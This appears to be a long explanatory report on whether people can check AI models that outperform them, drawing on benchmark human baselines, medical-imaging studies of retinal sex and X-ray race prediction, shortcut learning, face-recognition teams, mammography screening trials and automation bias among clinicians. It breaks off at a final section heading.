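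The index puts all the tests on one chart by dividing the best model's score by the human score, so 105% means a score 5% higher than people's. This makes tests hard to compare, because the highest possible result differs between them. People's accuracy on ImageNet is 94.9%, so a perfect model would reach about 105%, compared with 138% on OSWorld.

The human baselines behind the chart also differ widely. On MMLU, online workers without special training scored 34.5%. Nobody gave the whole test to a group of experts, but Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published it in 2020, estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They based this partly on the results of top candidates in real examinations and partly on educated guesses. A model that scores 85% is therefore far above the online workers but below the estimate for experts.

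The doctoral-level science test, GPQA, has a firmer baseline. David Rein and colleagues, who released it in 2023, paid specialists to write difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The question writers set the ground truth, and they know more about their own questions than anyone who takes the test. For most people, however, checking a model's answer to such a question is nearly as hard as answering it.

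Models first outscored people on SuperGLUE in January 2021, when a Microsoft model averaged 90.3, against 89.8 for people. Such a small lead is uncertain because people answered few questions, which Declerck and colleagues criticised. With about a hundred questions on one task, a human score near 90% could be off by six percentage points in either direction.

Faulty questions affect these examinations too. Stanford HAI reports that a review of nine tests found rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42%, with the highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its chart labels these figures "precision@50", which normally means the share of invalid questions among the 50 that a program ranked as most suspect. On that reading, the reviewers found 21 invalid questions in a GSM8K test set of more than a thousand. Even 21 invalid questions can decide the order of models that all score close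 to 100%.

### Questions that people find easy

In November 2026 researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of the opposite kind, made of questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong at least once in the spring or summer of 2026. The final version has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions within a group differ only in details.

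The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Small differences in single-try accuracy become large when every answer has to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its actual figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time.

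The best models also outscored individual people, even though the test was meant to be easy for people. Four people answered one question from each group, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and were right 90.8% of the time. This comparison is rough. Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score from 80.3% on a larger set. But they had also chosen the questions because models failed on them, although most of those models were older than the 18 in the final test. People did not answer the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

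People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about pictures, while models did the reverse. When a question asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. More than half of the counting errors were off by one. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on the strict measure fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on pictures.

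Some errors on text are also easy to see. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false assumption in the question. These shares are approximate because another model sorted the errors into types. A person who looks at the mugs can usually tell whether the model counted them correctly. It is harder to know which answers to check when about 97 in 100 are right.

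### Tasks that take hours or days

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on much longer work. Skilled people attempt each task first, and METR uses the time they need to measure its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

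A computer can check most of these tasks, for example by testing whether a program gives the right output or how fast it runs. Models did worse when people had to judge the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to compare with the coding results because they were measured against people's judgement.

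Measuring human performance is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of two specialists who each attempt 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece. Those 3,200 hours of work could easily cost more than a million dollars. With only two attempts per task, the result would also depend heavily on who took part.

The human times that METR already has are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that the original analysis averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed can look easier than it is. Accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could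 be between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A program can be easier to check than to write, since a person can run it and see what it does. But an automatic test only covers what its author thought of, and if the code would take a person 20 hours to write, reading it to look for a hidden fault may take much of that time.

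The table compares these tasks with traffic signs and photo geolocation.

| Task | Which people models have beaten | Source of the ground truth | Can a person check a single answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming German traffic signs | The average person and the best of eight candidates | Annotators with the full video frames | Yes for large images; small ones need a closer view |
| Locating photographs | Non-experts and many ranked players; the very best players are disputed | GPS tags or Street View coordinates | Often, by comparing the photograph with a map |
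| Naming objects (ImageNet) | One trained annotator in 2015, by a margin too small to be reliable; two of five trained people in 2020 | Online workers' labels, later corrected by trained reviewers | Usually, but breeds and species need expertise |
| Transcribing telephone calls | Ordinary professional transcribers, narrowly; not the best one on family calls | Careful human transcripts | Yes, by listening to the recording |
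| Predicting the next token | Nearly all of about 60 participants | The original text | Only if the original text is available |
| Doctoral-level science questions | Specialists in the same field | Question writers, with other specialists checking | Rarely, without training in the field |
| Simple questions (*Humanity's First Exam*) | The average of four people per question | The question writers' answers, after human review | Yes, usually in about a minute |
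| METR's coding and optimisation tasks | Most of the skilled people tested | Automatic tests and scores | Partly; running the program shows some faults but not all |

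## Tasks people can barely do

People do little better than guessing at some tasks that a model usually gets right, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina or a patient's race from an X-ray. Suppose a person guesses between two answers and the model is right 90% of the time. They will disagree in about half of the cases, and the model will be right in 90% of those too, so the disagreement doesn't help the person find the model's mistakes. To check the model, the person needs other evidence, such as the patient's records.

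### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They knew of no reliable way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on nearly 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients. The photographs came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

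Studies of this kind usually report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman's photograph a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Poplin and colleagues' networks reached 0.97 on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years in the larger group, where always guessing the average age gives an average error of 7.1 years.

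A model with an AUC of 0.97 can get fewer than 97% of answers right. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for a model that doctors built without writing any code. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. The drop came mainly from patients with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The model was right 69.4% of the time for these patients and 85.4% of the time for the other Moorfields patients.

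The model also identified sex correctly in 77% of the photographs that retina specialists had set aside as too poor to grade, so even those photographs retain some of the information that distinguishes the sexes.

Models do worse with less training data. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, used about 2,500 photographs and reached an AUC of 0.72 at best. The mix of patients may matter too. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, used 135,667 photographs from a varied group of clinic patients and still reached only 0.80.

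Differences between the men and women in age, ethnicity, blood sugar or severity of disease are unlikely to explain the models' results. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used 2,967 retinal photographs from patients with diabetic eye disease and matched the men and women on all four. The better of their two models still had an AUC of 0.75.

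### Verifying what nobody can see

Researchers can check these scores against patient records without seeing the difference themselves. Korot and colleagues also had a genetic test to compare with the recorded sex. The two disagreed for one photograph in their test set, and the model's answer matched the genetic test. That match is only suggestive, because the model got about one photograph in seven wrong.

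Testing a model on images from other hospitals helps show whether it depends on something local, such as a particular camera. Researchers can also test a suspected cue by deleting or inserting it, as Durrieu and colleagues did with street scenes. The most thorough use of these methods is a study of race in medical images.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which they treat as a social category, not a genetic one. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the collection used in training and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from other collections. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients on chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (AUC 0.81).

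The study did not measure how well people do this, relying instead on a widespread belief among radiologists that it is almost impossible. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues later gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. They were fairly good at judging sex, much worse at judging age, and only slightly better than chance at judging race. A model trained on X-rays and text, with no race labels, contained enough information to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

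Black and White patients might differ in build, bone density or how often they have certain diseases, and a network could be detecting those differences. To test such explanations, Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from these facts without any image, and they also altered the X-rays. The table combines their results with figures for parts of the image, which come from an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The rows use different collections and groups of patients, so small differences between them mean little.

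| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases only | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightness of bone capped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray of 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| X-ray with random noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
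| X-ray with one of nine squares blacked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| One of the nine squares only | 0.60 to 0.88 |

Even combined, the suspected differences did not come close to explaining the networks' scores. More than one part of the X-ray carried the signal. Each of the three squares along the top, used alone, gave predictions almost as good as those from the whole image, though the lower middle square gave poor ones.

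The researchers also used filters to separate broad shapes from fine texture. Networks trained on either kind of image still predicted race well. Some of the texture images were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Performance dropped more on the noisy and blurred images in the table, perhaps partly because the networks had trained only on normal ones.

However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore have contributed more to performance than the recorded diagnoses suggest, although balancing the data may also have left the network with fewer examples.

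Later work points to the way hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarise two such findings in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. William Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a good deal to the prediction of race. In 2023 John Burns and colleagues predicted race from only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, without their positions.

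Studies of heart images also suggest that models predict race from indirect cues. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks predicted race from heart MRI scans mostly using fat under the skin and image artefacts, and they still did well after the researchers removed the heart from the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of age and sex from ultrasound videos carried over to another institution, but predictions of race did not. The original X-ray result did carry over, and nobody has fully explained it.

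### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network trained to diagnose disease can contain information about patients' race even if it was never trained to predict race. To test this, researchers freeze the trained network and train only a new final layer to predict race from its internal values. Banerjee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients this way. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 with a network trained using several recommended precautions, such as including only X-rays taken from the front or back.

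Cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC for race at another hospital from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed (0.742 to 0.738). At the original hospital, cropping did not change the AUC for race, so the benefit is modest.

These figures show that the information is available, but not that it affects a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues found that their model missed disease more unevenly across racial groups than radiologists did. But Sutariya and Petersen note that such gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease.

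Banerjee and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model uses race to misclassify every Black patient, and radiologists cannot detect this from the images alone. An auditor with patient records could detect it by comparing the model's error rates across racial groups, but that comparison would not show which feature of an image caused a particular error.

### High scores from shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the test data but has no proper connection with the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, about 34% of the X-rays were labelled pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. Networks identified which of the two an X-ray came from with more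 than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the metal marker technicians use to show left and right, which differs between hospitals.

A model can score well at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays just by knowing which hospital each X-ray came from. Ranking every X-ray from Mount Sinai as more suspicious than every one from the National Institutes of Health gives an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on X-rays from both scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system.

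Networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) report in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that their models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Models trained on a collection from a single region also did badly elsewhere, though the researchers had expected such a collection to contain fewer shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute a similar drop to cues such as the type of X-ray machine and the patient's position in it.

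Testing at another hospital does not catch a shortcut that works in both places. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front. For patients who can stand, the beam usually enters from the back. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) reports that, among 112,104 X-rays, the odds of a recorded consolidation, a sign of fluid or infection in the lung, were more than three times as high when the beam entered from the front. A network could learn to treat the direction of the beam as a sign of disease, which would probably raise its score at most hospitals.

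A high score can also mislead when the image contains no such marks. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* describes a network whose predictions of testosterone from retinal photographs accounted for 48% of the variation between people. The figure was only 3% when the researchers trained and tested networks on women alone, and 4% when they did so on men alone. The original network had in effect learned to tell men from women, who have much less testosterone.

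A shortcut and a real skill can produce the same answer in a single case. If a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia, a network that detects the hospital's marker and one that detects diseased lung will both be right. A radiologist can at least look for signs of pneumonia, and it helps if the model indicates where they are. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that a reader who gets only a probability cannot check it against the image. When a model predicts race, or sex from a retina, even an accurate location would be little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for there.

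### Learning the skill from the model

People might become able to check a model if they could learn what it has learned. An early attempt to teach them failed. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify a patient's sex from hand X-rays, which it did with 95.9% accuracy. They showed 50 X-rays to two radiologists, who got 58% and 46% right. One radiologist then studied 70 other X-rays labelled with the patient's sex and the other studied 120, both with the help of attribution maps. When they repeated the test, they scored 58% and 42%.

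Someone guessing on 50 X-rays would usually score between 36% and 64%, so neither radiologist showed any sign of having learned the skill. The X-rays should have been easy, because the researchers had picked ones that the network got right with complete confidence. The maps often highlighted particular joints but didn't show what distinguished a man's joint from a woman's.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success with retinas by turning a network's cues into features people could measure. They used attribution maps to identify possible differences between male and female eyes, then tested nine of these on new photographs. Five held up, according to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a summary of the same work. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching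 points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

The team then taught these features to people. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than a group of 31 non-experts. After training, accuracy was still only about 66%, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. The paper gives the ophthalmologists' improvement as 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions, mainly because nearly everyone improved by a similar amount.

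The trained ophthalmologists probably did about as well as the network that the features came from. That network learned from only 3,306 photographs and had an AUC of 0.73. Similar networks from the same team are right 66% to 69% of the time. Much more accurate networks, such as Poplin and colleagues', may use features that nobody has identified yet.

To estimate how much this training would help someone check a better model, suppose a trained person is right 66% of the time, the model is right 86.5% of the time, as in the study by Korot and colleagues, and their errors are independent. The model is then right 93% of the time when the two agree and 77% when they disagree. Before the training, it was right 86.5% of the time either way. The person should still not overrule the model, but a disagreement is now a reason to look at the patient's record. The real benefit is probably smaller, because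 someone who learned the features from a network is likely to share some of its mistakes.

Researchers have also tried to teach people ideas from a chess program. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have found ideas that people have not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in the numbers that AlphaZero computes for each position. They searched for patterns in these numbers that consistently separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives.

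The researchers then filtered these patterns, which they call concepts. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. A concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people.

In the human study, four top grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first, though some improved much more than others. They learned from examples alone, since the concepts had no names or written explanations.

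With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of their improvement came from learning AlphaZero's ideas rather than from ordinary practice or a difference in difficulty between the two sets of positions. The test also counted AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so a player who learned one of its mistakes would have gained credit for it. The players were among the best in the world and already understood nearly everything else about the positions. The few ideas they learned from AlphaZero may help them judge moves based on those ideas, but not the many other moves that a much stronger player makes for reasons they have not learned.

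## What a less accurate checker can catch

A person who is right less often than a model can still notice many of its mistakes if the two tend to get different cases wrong. But the person will also disagree with the model in many cases where it is right. Whether the person improves the results therefore depends largely on what happens after a disagreement.

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose an average person checks the committee of networks that won the German traffic-sign contest. The committee was right 99.46% of the time and the average person 98.84%. If their errors are independent, the share of images that exactly one of them gets right is

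0.9946 × 0.0116 + 0.0054 × 0.9884 = 0.01154 + 0.00534 = 0.01688

The committee and the human checker disagree on about 1.7% of images, and the committee is right on 68% of those (0.01154 / 0.01688). This leaves out images that both get wrong in different ways, which would be rare enough to ignore.

If the person's answer always overrides the committee's, accuracy falls from 99.46% to the person's own 98.84%. If someone instead looks up the signs on which the two disagree in the full video frames, they find nearly all of the committee's errors.

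The results are much worse with a less accurate checker. In the second example, the task has two possible answers, the model is right 99% of the time and the person is right 70% of the time. The table compares the two examples, again assuming that the person's errors are independent of the model's.

| Per 10,000 cases | Traffic signs (99.46% and 98.84%) | Weaker checker (99% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|
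| Errors by the model | 54 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 169 | 3,040 |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is right | 68% | 98% |
| Model errors among the disagreements | 53 | 70 |
| Disagreements to review for each error found | 3 | 43 |
| Errors if the person always overrules the model | 116 | 3,000 |

If a person's errors are independent of the model's, the share of the model's errors they catch equals their own accuracy, so someone who is right 70% of the time catches 70% of the model's errors. The number of false alarms depends mostly on how often the person is wrong.

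Real errors often overlap. Suppose the average person makes the same mistake on half of the signs that the committee misreads. The person and the committee then disagree on only 116 images in 10,000, and the committee is right on 77% of those. The reviewer has less work but never sees half of the committee's errors, because the person and the committee agree on those images.

The German results allow a rough estimate of how many images both the committee and the best individual misread. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.014, which implies that for about 140 to 160 images, only one of the two was wrong. They made about 167 errors in total, so they probably shared between 4 and 14. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be less than one. Even with this overlap, that person would have caught about four-fifths or more of the committee's errors.

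Using a model's confidence to choose which answers to review can make checking much less work. Suppose the model that is right 99% of the time assigns 65% confidence to 200 of its 10,000 answers and about 99.7% to the rest, and that these figures match how often it is right. About 70 of its 100 errors are then among those 200 answers. Reviewing them finds about as many errors as reviewing all 3,040 answers on which the model and the weaker checker disagree.

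A model's confidence also helps decide when a person should overrule it. With two possible answers and independent errors, the person should overrule the model only when their chance of being right is higher than the model's stated confidence. The person who is right 70% of the time could therefore reduce the errors among the 200 doubtful cases from 70 to 60 by overruling the model on all of them. This small gain disappears if the person also finds those cases unusually hard.

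Stated confidence is sometimes inaccurate. The vision-language models that judged where photographs came from were at least 80% confident in most of the false claims they accepted.

### Comparing faces

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a good test of these calculations, because researchers have measured people, networks and combinations of the two on the same images. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people and four networks. The people included 57 forensic examiners, who compare faces for criminal cases. The examiners had three months to finish the test and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from confident that it showed the same person to confident that it did not.

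The typical examiner had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the typical student and 0.96 for the best network. The AUC measures how well the ratings separate pairs that show the same person from pairs that show different people. Still, 35% of the examiners scored higher than the best network.

To combine a person's rating with a network's, the researchers converted the network's similarity score to the same seven-point scale and averaged the two. One examiner and the best network together reached a median AUC of 1.0, so at least half of these combinations ranked every pair correctly. Two examiners together did worse. A confident rating moves the average more than a hesitant one, so nobody has to decide which rater to believe.

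The test had only 20 pairs of photographs, so one or two pairs can make the difference between a good score and a perfect one. NIST, the American standards institute that led the study, noted that forensic casework did not yet combine examiners and algorithms in this way.

A person who is less accurate than a network can still improve the result if the gap is small enough. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested 73 people on 84 pairs of faces, alongside a network from 2015 that had an AUC of 0.947. Averaging a person's judgments with the network's generally helped if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the network's, which means at least 0.855. People below that usually made the result worse. About a quarter of the 73 combinations did worse than the network alone.

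The researchers also reanalysed the 20-pair test from 2018. Combining each person's answers with the best network's gave an average AUC of 0.944, below the network's own 0.958. When they combined answers only for people whose accuracy was close enough to the network's, and otherwise used the network's answers alone, the average rose to 0.975. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because they chose the cut-off using the same results. They also weighted the person and the network equally, and giving the less accurate of the two less weight might allow more people to contribute.

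In these studies, people rated the faces without seeing the network's answer. In practice, a border officer or police investigator often sees it first. For *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 people judge 40 pairs of faces unaided and another 40 with the answers of a simulated recognition system. They correctly told the participants that the system was right 95% of the time.

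The participants scored 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system's help, but they would have scored 95% by accepting all of its answers. With help, they made an average of about 3.5 errors in 40 pairs, compared with the system's two. In earlier experiments by the same group, people had also overturned correct answers and missed wrong ones. Participants who said they trusted the system gained more from it but still averaged less than 95%. A few people reached 100%, so some checkers can improve on a system that is usually better than they are.

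Face recognition has improved a lot since these networks were built. Carragher and colleagues note that many leading algorithms are more than 99.9% accurate on high-quality images, while the average person gets 10% to 30% of unfamiliar pairs wrong. If an algorithm is 99.9% accurate, a person is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, the person would dispute about a fifth of the algorithm's decisions and be right in only one of every 250 disputes.

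Searching a large database is a different task from comparing two photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one of the best algorithms failed to find the right person in 0.15% of searches, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the algorithm maker Idemia says its algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on visa images than its 2025 entry.

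Police often search with much worse images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how US police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after a system matched him to a surveillance photograph. The article attributes the mistake to both the system and the people who failed to follow effective procedures. A blurred face may be as hard for a person to judge as for an algorithm, so someone checking such a match needs other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

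### Reading mammograms

Radiologists look for early signs of breast cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast). European screening programmes often have two radiologists read each examination. Software can now do about as well as a single radiologist, and sometimes better. A review of 16 studies, summarised in *ESR Essentials*, found that software had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for radiologists who read mammograms for a study. However, the software did no better than radiologists had done in ordinary screening.

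A larger comparison from Britain suggests that software is modestly better than a radiologist at finding cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms. The software flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer, while the first radiologist flagged 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because they count cancers found up to 39 months after the screening. The software was slightly worse at clearing healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%).

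The strongest evidence on using such software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score and provided the radiologists with decision support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, only one radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group.

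This approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False alarms did not rise significantly. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers found between screenings), but the difference was not statistically significant.

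MASAI shows that radiologists with this software can do better than two radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists added. Part of the benefit may come from how the trial divided the work, since radiologists gave the most attention to the examinations most likely to show cancer.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to sending disagreements for further review. Two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it, so neither the readers nor the software could simply overrule the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

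### Automation bias

Seeing a model's answer first can make a checker much less likely to notice an error in it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

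| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If the radiologists' errors had been independent of the suggestions, they would have done about equally well in both columns. Correct suggestions may also have raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop from what radiologists would achieve alone is probably smaller than the difference between the columns.

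The experiment does not show how often this happens in clinics. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than one would expect from a good product. Radiologists might have become suspicious of a system that was wrong so often, but they might also pay less attention to one that is almost always right.

Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, with and without AI. Among scans where the AI's findings were false, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group gave only 30 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on the experts.

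A warning may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Automation bias and overruling too many correct answers seem to call for opposite remedies. Telling people to trust a system more may lead them to overturn fewer correct answers, but also to catch fewer errors. Asking them to commit to an answer before they see the model's avoids this trade-off, at least at first, because it keeps the two judgements separate. They may still change their minds for a bad reason once they see the model's answer.

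### Doctors with diagnostic models

Diagnosing a patient from a written case involves weighing several possible diseases and deciding what to do next. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model helps with this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The score covered the diagnoses the doctors considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

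The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 could have scored much higher by copying its answers, but evidently most did not.

For several reasons, the result doesn't show that doctors only hinder GPT-4. Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the doctors had no training in using it and may have asked it narrower questions. Clinicians had already chosen and written up the relevant facts in each case, which is a large part of diagnosing a real patient. The comparison also used only a handful of cases. The researchers warned against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

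Later trials found larger benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases that required decisions about treatment and further care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The questions often had no single right answer, which may have given doctors more room to use the model's suggestions.

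*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a trial in which 70 clinicians and a model each assessed a case separately. The model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views. Clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the model's assessment before giving their own and 82% if they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% for clinicians with ordinary sources. The model alone scored 90%, but the differences between it and the two groups that used it were not statistically significant. Clinicians who used the model came close to its accuracy, but the trial found no evidence that they exceeded it.

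Doctors can also lose accuracy when a language model is wrong, even after training in the use of AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model on six cases to 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of such training. For some of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got advice without the errors.

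People without medical training can get even less out of a capable model. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in about a third of cases, no better than a group that used other sources. Some participants left out important details, and some did not pick the right condition from the models' suggestions.

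These trials used older models. Current models are considerably better, so doctors are probably further behind on written cases and less able to improve on a model's answer.

### The evidence from 106 experiments

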